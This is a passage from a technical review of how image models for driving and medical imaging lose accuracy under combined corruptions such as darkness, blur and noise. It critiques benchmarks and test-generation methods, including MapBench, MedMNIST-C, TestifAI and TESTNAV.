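| MapBench | MapTR | 50.3 | 45.5% | 47.0% |
| MapBench | VectorMapNet | 40.9 | 18.6% | 70.6% |

The losses are large and differ more between models than between the two faults. BEVerse and VectorMapNet perform moderately well under blur but almost fail in the dark, so a good result for one fault doesn't predict a good result for the other. Xie and colleagues note that motion blur hardly changes the overall distribution of pixel values but lowers the scores considerably. A monitor that checks only whether a frame is too dark or too bright would miss the blur.

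These figures allow a wide range of scores for a frame with both faults. If the losses add up, DETR3D would keep 29% of its score when the images are both dark and blurred. If the retained shares multiply, it would keep 42%. For BEVerse, adding the losses gives an impossible score below zero, so the interaction calculated by subtraction would have to be negative. RoboBEV doesn't include a combined test, which would measure the actual loss, though its software already contains both corruptions.

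A training comparison in MapBench suggests that performance under combined degradations could be hard to improve. Hao and colleagues trained MapTR with and without random changes to image brightness and colour. The changes raised the share of its score that MapTR kept in darkness from 30.7% to 45.5%, but lowered the share it kept under motion blur from 53.7% to 47.0%. On a night frame blurred by long exposure, this gain and loss would work against each other.

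*Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* has the most detailed figures for noise. Kamann and Rother tested segmentation models on Cityscapes with 19 corruptions, most of them from ImageNet-C. The best version of DeepLabv3+ had an mIoU of 78.6 on clean images and 64.1 with motion blur. With shot noise, it averaged only 19.4, even with the two strongest noise levels left out. A newer model, GSCNN, scored higher on clean images (80.9) but only 6.8 with shot noise.

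Kamann and Rother considered the usual noise corruptions unrealistic and designed one that affects dark pixels more than bright ones, as in a finished camera image, where brightening the dark tones also makes their noise more visible. DeepLabv3+ scored 50.2 with this noise. The measured loss from noise can therefore be 28 points or 59 points for the same model, depending on how the tester simulates it. The smaller loss doesn't prove that realistic noise is less harmful, because the levels of the two corruptions may not be equally strong.

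The paper opens with a street scene that has noise on the left half and blur on the right, so the two don't overlap. The scores also come from images with one corruption at a time.

### Faults in two sensors

The combinations in MapBench pair a camera fault with a fault in the lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. Hao and colleagues tested two models that use both sensors. The camera faults were the loss of some cameras' views ("Camera Crash") and the loss of random frames ("Frame Lost"). The lidar faults were lost echoes, interference from other scanners ("Crosstalk") and data from a scanner with fewer beams ("Cross-Sensor").

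MapTR scored 62.5 with both sensors intact, 39.1 after a camera crash, 41.5 with lidar crosstalk and 22.7 with both faults. The separate losses add up to 44.4 points and the joint loss is 39.8, so the interaction is −4.6. The interaction is negative for all 12 pairs in the results (six for each model). The results are less reassuring if each fault is assumed to remove a fixed share of the score rather than a fixed number of points. MapTR would then have scored 26.0 with both faults, more than it did, and 8 of the 12 pairs scored lower than expected. The four exceptions all involve missing echoes, which do little damage on their own.

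These results show that a second kind of sensor only partly compensates for faults in the first, and that little performance remains when both are impaired. But they can't show what happens when a single camera image is dark, blurred and noisy at once, because a lidar fault leaves the camera image unchanged. The model can still find the edges and textures in it.

The degradations in each pair also have no common cause. A failed camera does not make interference between laser scanners more likely. An appendix lists more natural pairs, such as fog affecting both sensors or darkness with a weaker scanner, but the results tables don't include them.

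A degraded camera can make a system that combines camera and lidar perform worse than lidar alone. Xie and colleagues tested BEVFusion with intact lidar, and it scored 71.4 with clean camera images, 69.8 with motion blur and 67.9 with darkened images. A version that used only lidar scored 69.3, so the blurred images still helped slightly, while the dark ones lowered the score. The model evidently kept relying on the dark images when it should have ignored them. The difference is small, but it undermines the common assumption that an extra sensor can only help.

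### Vision-language models in the car

Driving research increasingly uses vision-language models, which take images and text and can answer questions about a scene. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models, including Alpamayo-1.5, which NVIDIA designed for driving. They degraded the images with glare, fog, motion blur or a partly covered lens, one at a time. They did not test darkness or noise.

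On 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests, the corruptions lowered no model's score by more than 2.2 points. Scores on clean images were only between 45.5% and 55.8%. The models may handle poor images well, or they may be able to answer many of the questions from general knowledge of traffic rules. Testing them without images would distinguish between these explanations.

Questions about which objects are present, how many there are and where they are depend more on the image. On 1,117 such questions, glare reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1% to 29.5%. Motion blur lowered its accuracy by less than a point, but lowered that of Alpamayo-1.5 by nearly 6 points. The blur smeared the whole image horizontally over 15 to 34 pixels, about as far as the crossing car in the earlier example of a 30 ms exposure. DriveFusionQA, a small model specialised in driving, scored 1 to 2 points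 higher with every corruption than without. This is more likely to be due to chance, or to the model making little use of the image, than to any benefit from the corruptions.

Confidence didn't fall along with accuracy. Mammen and colleagues report that the average gap between the two grew from 49.5 points on clean images to 63.4 with glare for Qwen3.5-9B. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% on clean images and 93% with glare, when it got less than a third of the answers right. Its uncertainty score also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. With glare, the uncertainty score of another model, LLaVA-OneVision, became almost no better than chance at this.

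The study also tested a method that highlights the parts of the image the model attends to most. It raised Alpamayo-1.5's accuracy on the driving theory questions by 7.5 points with motion blur and 7.4 points on clean images, so it improved the model's answers in general rather than specifically repairing the damage from blur. The model's confidence also became less reliable. The method usually added less than a second per question, but up to about 3 seconds in one test. At 50 km/h, a car travels nearly 14 m in one second.

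## Measured losses in medical image classifiers

In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024) report that networks misclassified 15.3% of clean chest X-rays and 30.5% of the same X-rays after software added random mixtures of five corruptions. Training on corrupted images lowered the error rate on the mixtures to 20.6%. This is the study that Arif and colleagues cite for their claim about medical imaging.

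### Random mixtures of five corruptions

The networks classified X-rays from children aged 1 to 5 as showing pneumonia or not. To save computing time, the researchers used versions shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels, with 4,708 images for training and 624 for testing. An automated search produced ten network designs, so the result didn't depend on just one. In a second experiment, the networks classified breast ultrasound images as showing a tumour or not. These images were resized to 500 × 500 pixels, with 545 for training and 156 for testing.

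The five corruptions were Gaussian noise, increased contrast, blur, rotation by up to 90 degrees either way, and tilt, which makes the image look as if it were viewed at an angle. Each corruption had a 50% chance of being applied to each test image, so an image had 2.5 corruptions on average, and about 81% of images had at least two. The researchers repeated the random draw 200 times and averaged the error rates.

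They then trained each design again after replacing half of the training images with corrupted copies. Each corruption affected 10% of the training set, and no training image had more than one.

The appendix lists the error rate of every network, but its column headings appear to be swapped. As printed, they would mean training on corrupted images made almost every network worse, which contradicts the paper's text. The averages below assume the text is correct.

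| Images | Clean images, ordinary training | Mixtures, ordinary training | Mixtures, training with corrupted images | Always giving the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 30.5% | 20.6% | 37.5% |
| Breast ultrasound | Not reported | 23.7% | 18.6% | 17.4% |

On the X-rays, the mixtures caused about 95 extra errors among 624 images, and the new training removed about two thirds of them. The error rate fell by 9.86 percentage points, and all ten designs improved. The reported p-value of 0.000977, or 1 in 1,024, is the smallest this test can produce with ten pairs. This is good evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on the network design. It is much weaker evidence that the benefit would extend to other patients, because all ten designs used the same training and test images.

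Training on single corruptions therefore helped with mixtures, as it did to some extent in the experiments by Mason and colleagues. But Chuah and colleagues report only an average over all the mixtures, so the improvement could be large on images with one or two corruptions and almost zero on images with four or five, where Mason and colleagues' networks rarely beat chance. The average also doesn't show how any two corruptions interact.

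The loss of accuracy on clean images is less certain. Networks trained with 20% of their images altered by one corruption did about as well on clean X-rays as the original networks. Error on clean images rose by more than 3 points only when at least 80% of a network's training images were altered. The study doesn't report error on clean images for the networks trained on all five corruptions.

### Why the ultrasound gain may not be real

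About 82.6% of the ultrasound images show a tumour, so a program that labelled every image "tumour" would be wrong on only 17.4% of them. After training on corrupted images, the ten networks were wrong on 18.6%. Only three did better than this program, and none by more than 0.3 percentage points.

The error rate on ultrasound fell by 5.15 points (p = 0.00684), with eight designs improving and two getting worse. A network that answered "tumour" more often would also have made fewer errors, so the drop may not mean that the networks got better at reading degraded images. The improvement amounts to about eight of the 156 test images. The 200 random draws corrupt the same images each time, so they don't make the test set any larger.

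The X-ray result doesn't have this problem, because always answering "pneumonia" would give an error rate of 37.5%, far above the retrained networks' 20.6%.

### False alarms or missed disease

An error rate counts all mistakes alike, so Chuah and colleagues also report precision, the share of positive results that are correct, and recall, the share of diseased patients that the network identifies. They measured both on X-rays with one type of corruption at a time. As they corrupted more of the test images, the precision of the original networks tended to fall while recall stayed high. They suggest that the noise may have biased the networks toward negative results.

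The figures instead suggest that corruption makes the network favour positive answers. The test set has 390 X-rays with pneumonia and 234 without. Suppose a network finds 371 of the 390 cases, a recall of 95%, and makes 95 errors in total. It has missed 19 cases and raised 76 false alarms, so its precision is 371 / (371 + 76), or 83%. If corruption raises the total to 156 errors while recall stays the same, the network still misses 19 cases but raises 137 false alarms, and its precision falls to 73%. A shift towards negative answers would have lowered recall, because the network would have missed more pneumonia.

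In one of the published peer reviews, the reviewer asked for sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity, the share of healthy patients that the network correctly classifies as healthy. Specificity would have made the problem easier to see, because in this example it falls from 68% to 41%, so the network would wrongly flag more than half of the healthy children.

The training data may explain why the errors went in this direction. About 74% of the images used to develop the X-ray networks show pneumonia, and a network may default to the more common class when an image is too degraded to classify. If so, a network developed for a screening programme, where most people are healthy, could make the more dangerous error of missing disease when images are poor, though the study doesn't test this.

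### How realistic the mixtures are

Two of the five corruptions, rotation and tilt, change the geometry of the image. A chest X-ray turned on its side loses almost no information, and a clinic's software could turn it back. Three quarters of the test images were rotated, tilted or both. Only one in eight combined two or more of the other corruptions (noise, contrast and blur) without rotation or tilt. Since rotation and tilt were among the most harmful corruptions on their own, they may account for much of the doubling in errors.

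The other three corruptions are only loosely related to the faults of real X-rays. The contrast change raises contrast by multiplying each pixel's distance from the average brightness by 3.3, but scattered radiation or a badly chosen display setting can also lower it. The blur is Gaussian according to the text and a disc-shaped defocus according to a table, but neither imitates the blur caused by a child moving during the exposure.

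Every corruption also had a fixed strength or range. For noise and blur, the researchers chose the weakest ImageNet-C level, which is designed for photographs about 224 pixels wide. The table lists the blur size as 3 pixels, more than a tenth of the width of a 28-pixel X-ray. On an original X-ray 1,500 pixels wide, the same proportion would be about 160 pixels. A mild setting for a photograph may therefore have been quite strong for these images.

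This may help explain why blur did more harm than noise or contrast, even though the blurred images were closer to the originals. Their average SSIM was 0.827, compared with 0.678 for noise and 0.632 for contrast. Noise lowers SSIM in all smooth areas of an image, but a network can average out much of the noise. Blur changes smooth areas very little but removes fine detail that the network may need.

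The 50% chance for each corruption was also chosen for the test rather than estimated from clinical images. Chuah and colleagues acknowledge that the method won't necessarily produce a classifier ready for clinical use, and that such use would require validation on new clinical data.

### Losses across twelve medical datasets

MedMNIST-C covers a much wider range of images, all at 224 × 224 pixels, but applies its corruptions one at a time. Di Salvo and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each class, averaged across the classes. A program that always answered "tumour" would score only 50% on a two-class task, however common tumours were, so this measure avoids the problem in the ultrasound experiment. The table shows averages over the 12 datasets.

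| Network | Clean images | Corrupted images | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 |

AlexNet and ViT-B/16 are almost equally accurate on clean images, but AlexNet loses more than twice as much accuracy on corrupted ones. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and compares them across the whole picture. Its advantage was greatest under noise, where its error was half of AlexNet's after adjusting for the number of images in each class. Under blur, its error was 77% of AlexNet's.

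ResNet50 lost more than the older AlexNet, although ResNet50 does better on the corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that training set size may matter. Some medical datasets are tiny compared with ImageNet, and the breast ultrasound set has only 546 training images.

They also trained a smaller network, ResNet18, on corrupted images and measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC). For two classes, AUC is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. Without training on corrupted images, ResNet18 averaged 84.1% on the corrupted test images. Training on the same types of corruption as in the test raised this by 9.2 points.

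The gain was only 4.0 points when training excluded the group of corruptions being tested, such as all types of blur. RandAugment, a general-purpose method that randomly alters training images without using medical knowledge, produced almost the same gain (3.9 points). On the pneumonia X-rays, RandAugment's gain was slightly larger, at 8.7 points compared with 7.9.

More than half of the benefit therefore depended on knowing in advance which kinds of fault the test would contain. The networks in Chuah and colleagues' study had this advantage because they were trained and tested on the same five corruptions. Their improvement on the X-ray mixtures would probably have been smaller if the test had included a fault missing from the training.

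### Photographs of X-rays

*RoMIA* (Anand, Krithivasan and Roy, 2024) tests networks on smartphone photographs of chest X-rays. In places with few radiologists, staff sometimes photograph an X-ray and send the picture through a messaging app. The photograph can combine glare, a slanted view, blur, compression damage and moiré, the wavy stripes that appear when a camera photographs a screen's pixel grid.

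Researchers trained six networks on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, to recognise five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The networks' AUC was 10% to 14% lower on photographs of X-rays than on the original digital images. The photographs had real combinations of faults, so this is a measured loss under compound degradation. But nobody measured the effect of each fault separately, and most of the faults came from photographing a finished X-ray, so the loss can't be used to estimate the effect of a low radiation dose combined with a patient's movement.

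Anand and colleagues recovered about a third of the loss with three changes. First, they replaced a quarter of the training images with copies with simulated glare, moiré or tilt. They then trained the networks briefly on CheXpert images blended with 500 X-rays from another source. Finally, before classifying an image, they removed some of its finest detail, where most of the noise was. Together these changes raised AUC by 3% to 5% and reduced wrong classifications by an average of 22.6%.

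The reported gain may be somewhat too high. The researchers tried several simulated faults, including blur and changes in brightness and contrast, and kept the three that worked best. They say these three may have done best because the test consists of photographs. If they chose them using the test photographs, some of the improvement comes from fitting the method to that test.

### Clean accuracy as a guide to robustness

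A clinic choosing between two classifiers will usually see their scores on good images. Chong, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correlations between Performance of Deep Networks and Its Robustness*, found that these scores can be misleading. They tested 28 networks on CheXpert images with six types of corruption at ten severity levels. Their summary doesn't mention combinations of corruptions.

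Networks that had been more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs before their medical training tended to be more robust on corrupted X-rays. Higher accuracy on clean X-rays did not reliably predict robustness, and under strong corruption the networks with lower clean scores tended to be more robust. If robustness here means a small drop from the clean score, part of the reason may be that a lower clean score leaves less room for a drop. EfficientNet models tended to be robust, while ResNet models tended to be vulnerable whatever their size, which agrees with the result for ResNet50 in MedMNIST-C.

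### Training against deliberate attacks

Developers sometimes make networks more robust through adversarial training, which trains them on images with tiny changes calculated to cause wrong answers. This doesn't necessarily help with ordinary image faults. When Chuah and colleagues tried one version, the networks did better on noise and contrast, but rotation, tilt and blur still harmed their performance about as much as before.

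Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, combined adversarial training with training on altered contrast. They used chest X-rays, lung ultrasound and 1024 × 1024 pixel mammograms. They tested contrast changes and deliberate attacks separately, and don't report a test with both on the same image. They didn't test darkness, blur or noise.

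The contrast tests used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. If a network gives a 90% probability of disease, the squared difference is 0.01 when the patient has the disease and 0.81 when the patient doesn't, so confident errors make the score much worse. Networks that hadn't trained on contrast changes, including those with adversarial training, did much worse on high-contrast X-rays. Contrast had only a small effect on the 28-pixel X-rays, but the two results may not conflict, because the images, tasks and contrast changes were different, and the Brier score can change when a network's confidence changes but its final answer doesn't.

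The combined method was usually best or second best on each test. It didn't reduce clean accuracy on X-rays or mammograms, but slightly reduced it on ultrasound. The ultrasound set consists of 3,119 frames from only 195 videos, and the paper doesn't say whether each video's frames were kept together when the data was split into training and test sets. If they weren't, the networks may have been trained on frames nearly identical to the test frames, which would make the scores too high.

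### Fine detail and small fractures

Anand and colleagues could remove much of the fine detail from chest X-rays without lowering the scores on clean images. An enlarged heart or fluid around a lung is large enough to remain visible in a blurry image, but a crack in a small bone may be only a few pixels wide and could disappear.

In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a network for detecting fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. The 640 test images came from full-size hospital X-rays, mostly 1,000 to 1,600 pixels wide. A separate program cropped the area around the bone and resized it to 240 × 240 pixels for the network. Resolution affected accuracy most, and Gaussian blur caused the largest drop among the corruptions.

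The comparison between blur and noise isn't quite fair, because the noise was weak. Its largest standard deviation was 6 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, or about 2.4% of the range, compared with 8% in the study by Chuah and colleagues. The network performed better with coloured noise than with grey noise of the same strength, probably because coloured noise adds a separate random error to each of the three colour channels. Averaging the channels reduces that noise by about 42%, whereas grey noise is identical in all three and doesn't cancel.

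Lin, Yoon and colleagues found that accuracy correlated strongly with a measure combining PSNR and SSIM, whereas Chuah and colleagues found that SSIM poorly predicted how much a corruption harmed a classifier of 28-pixel X-rays. Both results can be right because the studies made different comparisons. Lin, Yoon and colleagues varied the strength of each corruption, and a stronger blur lowers both similarity to the original and accuracy. Chuah and colleagues compared different corruptions at one setting each, so SSIM could predict harm only if it reflected which kinds of damage affect the network most.

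Most of the wrist tests applied one fault at a time, but three used screenshots of the X-ray in ordinary viewing software. A screenshot can lower the resolution and change the contrast at once. These tests therefore came closer to a combined degradation that occurs in practice, but they don't separate the two effects.

One processing step meant to make X-rays easier to read increased the number of fractures the network missed. It strengthens the contrast separately in each small area of the image, which can also exaggerate noise and false edges. About three quarters of the wrist X-rays in this dataset show no fracture, so the increase is consistent with the network predicting the more common answer when it is uncertain. But the processing may also have made fractures harder to distinguish from the bone's normal texture. A hospital that changes its display or processing settings should therefore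 check again how many cases the network misses, even if the new images look better to its radiologists.

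## Searching for harmful combinations before a model is used

Corruptions usually combine in far too many ways to test them all. Four corruptions, each at six severity levels (0 to 5), make 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 combinations. One of these is the clean image, 20 have a single corruption, 150 have two, 500 have three and 625 have all four. Testing them all on 10,000 images would take nearly 13 million predictions. The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, at the same six levels, would make about 470 billion combinations. If the order of corruptions matters, as it does for blur and noise, the four corruptions alone require 18,321 tests.

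A tester therefore has to choose which combinations to test. Researchers have tried covering every pair of settings, searching for the most harmful combinations, and sampling combinations by how likely they are to occur.

### Covering every pair of settings

Combinatorial testing, an established method for ordinary software, uses a small set of tests in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. Suppose a tester wants to combine darkness, blur, noise and compression, each of which can be absent (0), mild (1) or strong (2). There are 81 possible combinations, but the nine below contain every pair.

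| Test | Darkness | Blur | Noise | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Strong darkness occurs with strong blur in test 9, with strong noise in test 7 and with strong compression in test 8. But no test combines strong darkness, strong blur and strong noise, which is the mixture to expect from a camera at night. The nine tests also can't measure interactions. For example, only test 9 has both strong darkness and strong blur, and it also has mild noise, so a low score there could come from any of the three.

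Covering every pair of settings instead of every full combination saves more tests as the number of levels grows. Two corruptions at six levels each have 36 pairs of settings, so covering every pair among four corruptions takes at least 36 tests, still a small fraction of the 1,296 possible combinations.

The argument for concentrating on pairs comes from ordinary software. Studies by NIST, the US standards institute, between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two conditions caused most failures and that progressively fewer failures required three or more, according to its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. For example, a program might fail only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2. For very strong assurance, NIST suggests covering all combinations of four to six settings. With only four corruptions, that would mean running all 1,296 tests.

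Neural networks may not follow this pattern. A programming error often causes a failure under a specific condition, whereas a network's accuracy tends to fall gradually as the image gets worse. Mason and colleagues' networks performed far better with pairs of corruptions than with five or six, so testing only pairs would have made them look much more robust than they were.

Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried pairwise testing on three networks that predict a steering angle from road images. They used 19 images and seven kinds of change, each with ten settings: blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scaling, shear (slanting the image) and shifting. For each image, they kept only the settings that individually changed every network's steering angle by no more than 2.5 degrees. They then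 generated tests covering every pair of the remaining settings, usually about 120 tests per image.

The combined tests exposed failures that none of the changes had caused alone. For one image, 29 of 121 tests changed the steering angle of a network called Autumn by more than the tolerance, and 95 did the same to a second network, Chauffeur. The third network, Rambo, stayed within 2.5 degrees in every test on eight of the 19 images.

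However, these failures don't necessarily involve interactions between the changes. A test could apply up to seven changes at once, but the tolerance stayed the same regardless of the number. If seven changes each turned the steering by 2 degrees in the same direction, simply adding their effects would give 14 degrees.

Some changes may also alter the correct answer, because shifting or rotating a picture moves the road in it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore also compared the three networks with each other. Across all 19 images, the networks disagreed by more than 2.5 degrees in 85% of the tests and by more than 7.5 degrees in 32%. The 85% figure means little, because the networks can disagree by that much on an unaltered image. They differed by 5.3 degrees before any change in the one example for which the study lists predictions.

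The tests contain no dark or noisy images, because the settings only increase brightness and contrast, and the seven changes don't include noise. The lack of noise may be one reason the order of the changes made little difference to the results.

Pairwise coverage can also show which real images are missing from a dataset. According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* applies the idea to conditions in driving scenes, including time of day, sky, rain and reflections on the road. Checking *ACDC* this way would show that it has no images of rainy nights.

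### Predicting untested combinations

*TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) describes a way to run every test with up to two corruptions and predict the results of the rest. With three corruptions at six levels, a tester runs 91 tests, including the one on clean images, and predicts the results of 125. With four corruptions, the tester runs 171 and predicts 1,125.

The simplest way to predict accuracy under combined corruptions is to assume that they act independently. If a model gets 90% of images right under one corruption, 80% under another and 70% under a third, its expected accuracy under all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. If the accuracy measured under pairs of corruptions fits this kind of product, a tester can use the same calculation for three.

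The published formula predicts too low a score for a model that makes mistakes on clean images. One detector in the study scored 82.2% on clean images, so the formula would predict a score of 0.822 × 0.822, or 68%, for two harmless changes. Dividing the product by the clean score once for each corruption after the first would correct this.

Because corruptions often interact, Arif and colleagues instead predict results with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts tests by a series of conditions, such as whether the blur is above level 2, and predicts the average result of the measured tests in the same group. In experiments on four image models and one text model, the error in the average score was below 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer model predictions than a full test. Part of that reduction came from ending a test early once its score had settled.

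Two of the experiments used driving images. One tested YOLOv11, an object detector, on 1,000 street images with changes in position, scale, contrast and brightness. The other tested a traffic-sign classifier with darkening, video transmission errors, Gaussian blur and overexposure. The conditions in the traffic-sign test are closer to those of a poor night image, although the test adds no noise and its blur imitates poor focus rather than movement.

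Predictions for the most severe combinations can be less accurate than the average error suggests. A decision tree can predict only averages of results in its training data, so it can't predict that three strong corruptions will do more damage than the worst measured pair. In one experiment, the error in the average score reached 10.9 percentage points when all three corruptions were at level 3 or higher.

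The forest's predictions were within 10 points for more than 90% of the combinations, but this figure includes the 91 tests on which the forest was trained. If the forest reproduced those almost exactly, as many as one in six of its predictions for the other 125 combinations could be off by more than 10 points.

Arif and colleagues acknowledge that TestifAI may misjudge a model whose behaviour under three or more corruptions can't be predicted from its behaviour under pairs. Adding a modest number of tests with three corruptions improved the predictions. A safety tester would probably do best to run those extra tests on severe combinations, where the predictions are most likely to be wrong.

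### Large losses on images that still look right

If an image is too degraded for anyone to recognise what is in it, a model's wrong answer reveals little about the model. TESTNAV, a later method from the same group, therefore searches for combinations that greatly reduce accuracy while keeping the image close to the original. These two aims usually conflict, as in this invented example.

| Combination | Loss of accuracy (points) | SSIM |
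|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.90 |
| B | 30 | 0.70 |
| C | 25 | 0.60 |
| D | 50 | 0.40 |

B is preferable to C because it causes a larger loss and leaves the image closer to the original. Among A, B and D, the options that cause a larger loss also change the image more. These three form the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

TESTNAV looks for the front with NSGA-II, an algorithm loosely modelled on evolution:

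1. It picks 110 combinations at random, applies each to the whole image set, and measures the loss of accuracy and the similarity to the originals.
2. It creates new combinations by mixing the severity levels of existing ones and making small random changes. For example, levels of (0, 4, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1, 3) might produce (1, 3, 1, 0).
3. It measures any new combination that it hasn't already tested.
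4. It ranks the old and new combinations together. Those that no other combination beats come first, followed by those that only the first group beats, and so on.
5. It keeps the best 110. If there are too many of equal rank, it prefers those whose results differ most from their neighbours', so that the search doesn't settle on one kind of failure.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its test budget.

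For the image experiment, Arif and colleagues used CaiT-S36, a vision transformer that correctly classified 86.7% of the clean photographs in Tiny-ImageNet. They ran all 1,296 combinations to find the true front, then measured how quickly TESTNAV could find it.

They did this using two measures of similarity, SSIM and kernel inception distance (KID). Like FID in the driving studies, KID compares whole sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. A separate trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and KID measures how much the lists for the altered images differ from those for the clean ones.

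| Corruptions present | Possible combinations | On the front with SSIM | On the front with KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| Two | 150 | 12 | 7 |
| Three | 500 | 4 | 14 |
| Four | 625 | 2 | 2 |

The SSIM and KID fronts each have 27 combinations. Two or more corruptions are present in 18 of those on the SSIM front and 23 of those on the KID front, so testing only single corruptions would miss most of either front. Even so, a single corruption is much more likely to be on the front than a combination of all four. With SSIM, 9 of the 20 single corruptions are on it, compared with 2 of the 625 combinations of all four.

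The search score is the share of the front found so far, averaged over the whole search. A random order scores about 0.5 because it has found about half of the front by the halfway point. In the experiment with SSIM, random search scored 0.510 and TESTNAV scored 0.704, so TESTNAV found a typical member of the front after testing about 30% of the combinations, rather than about half. With KID, the scores were 0.503 and 0.686.

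A much simpler method might have done better than TESTNAV. It would test all the single corruptions first, then combinations of two, three and finally four, in random order within each group. Its expected score, calculated from the counts in the table, is about 0.86 with SSIM and 0.75 with KID, both higher than TESTNAV's. Arif and colleagues argue that fixed orders are ineffective because similarity doesn't fall steadily as corruptions are added, but they don't report testing this order.

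The simple order would be slow to find the whole front, because the last two members are among the final 625 tests. A tester who stopped after the pairs would have run 171 tests and found 21 of the 27 members with SSIM, but only 11 with KID.

TESTNAV's advantage also depends on the task. On text and computer code, at least one simpler search method scored higher in five of six comparisons.

The photographs show neither roads nor patients, so the image results don't transfer directly to driving or medical imaging. The corruptions are also listed with noise before blur, but in a camera, blur occurs before noise.

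Rewarding similarity can also steer the search away from realistic night images. In the SSIM example near the start, halving the brightness and adding noise gave a score of only 0.36. Such an image can be on the front only if it causes a larger loss than every combination that is rated more similar to the original. A driver might still see the pedestrian in it, so the model's failure would matter.

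High similarity doesn't guarantee that the image still contains the answer. Blur can erase a hairline fracture while leaving most of an X-ray almost unchanged. KID has a similar weakness. In the TestifAI study, Arif and colleagues found that images with equal KID scores could be recognisable or unrecognisable. Someone therefore has to look at the images on the front before treating them as evidence of a fault in the model.

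### Drawing combinations from a causal model

TESTNAV and pairwise testing don't account for how likely a combination is. Drenkow and Unberath designed RobustCLEVR to do so with a causal model, a set of rules in which the strength of one fault can depend on the strength of another.

For a night camera, such a model could draw a random light level, calculate the exposure time and gain from it, and then calculate the blur from the exposure time and a random speed. It would rarely produce an image with the heavy blur of a 30 ms exposure but the low noise of full daylight, whereas a grid of 1,296 combinations gives that image the same weight as any other.

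RobustCLEVR uses computer-generated scenes of simple objects and adds clouds, blur, a gamma change (which alters the mid-tones), lens distortion, motion blur, defocus and noise, in that order. The strength of each fault is meant to depend on the one before it.

Drenkow and Unberath tested six models that learn to divide an image into objects without labelled examples. They scored the models by mIoU, calculated for objects instead of classes. The table shows the scores of two of the models on 10,000 scenes, with faults accumulating from left to right. They ran the test once with mostly mild faults and once with fault strengths spread more evenly.

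| Model | Strengths | Clean | Clouds | + Blur | + Gamma | + Lens distortion | + Motion blur | + Defocus | + Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAIR | Mostly mild | 73.3 | 69.6 | 68.7 | 58.7 | 53.2 | 46.5 | 46.4 | 47.1 |
| GNM | Mostly mild | 61.3 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 53.7 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 47.1 |
| SPAIR | Even | 72.9 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 46.8 | 41.9 | 36.7 | 36.1 | 37.0 |
| GNM | Even | 61.0 | 53.9 | 50.8 | 53.3 | 51.2 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 44.7 |

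SPAIR leads GNM by 12 points on clean images. With all seven faults, the two models are level when most faults are mild, and SPAIR is nearly 8 points behind when the faults are more even in strength. A developer's choice between them would therefore depend on the assumed mixture of faults. GNM's score rises slightly when the gamma change is added, perhaps because the change restores some of the contrast that the clouds removed.

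The experiment doesn't show how much the dependence between faults contributed, because Drenkow and Unberath compare these results with tests that applied each fault alone. Those tests removed both the dependence between faults and their joint occurrence. SPAIR was weak against gamma changes alone, scoring 25.2 compared with GNM's 45.5 when all strengths were equally likely. This weakness may explain most of the reversal. A third test, with all seven faults present but their strengths drawn independently, would isolate the effect of dependence.

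Under the published rules, the faults also depend on each other less than the design suggests. Stronger blur leads to a stronger gamma change, but dense clouds reduce the blur to its minimum, and a strong gamma change reduces the lens distortion. The range of motion blur doesn't depend on the distortion. The rules for defocus and noise include earlier faults, but the conditions that would change the outcome have almost no chance of occurring.

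So only one of the six links makes the next fault stronger, and none connects darkness with motion blur or noise. Drenkow and Unberath say they wrote the rules to produce varied and complex images, and don't claim that the rules match real cameras. The experiment shows that the choice of mixture can change which model looks better, but it doesn't test the mixture that physics predicts for a night street.

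*Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) proposes applying causal methods to real images with natural mixtures of faults to estimate how sensitive a model is to each cause, such as lighting, exposure, sensor sensitivity or denoising. These estimates could be more useful to a carmaker than a score for "blur", because engineers can change an exposure limit or a denoising setting.

### What search and sampling can tell a safety assessor

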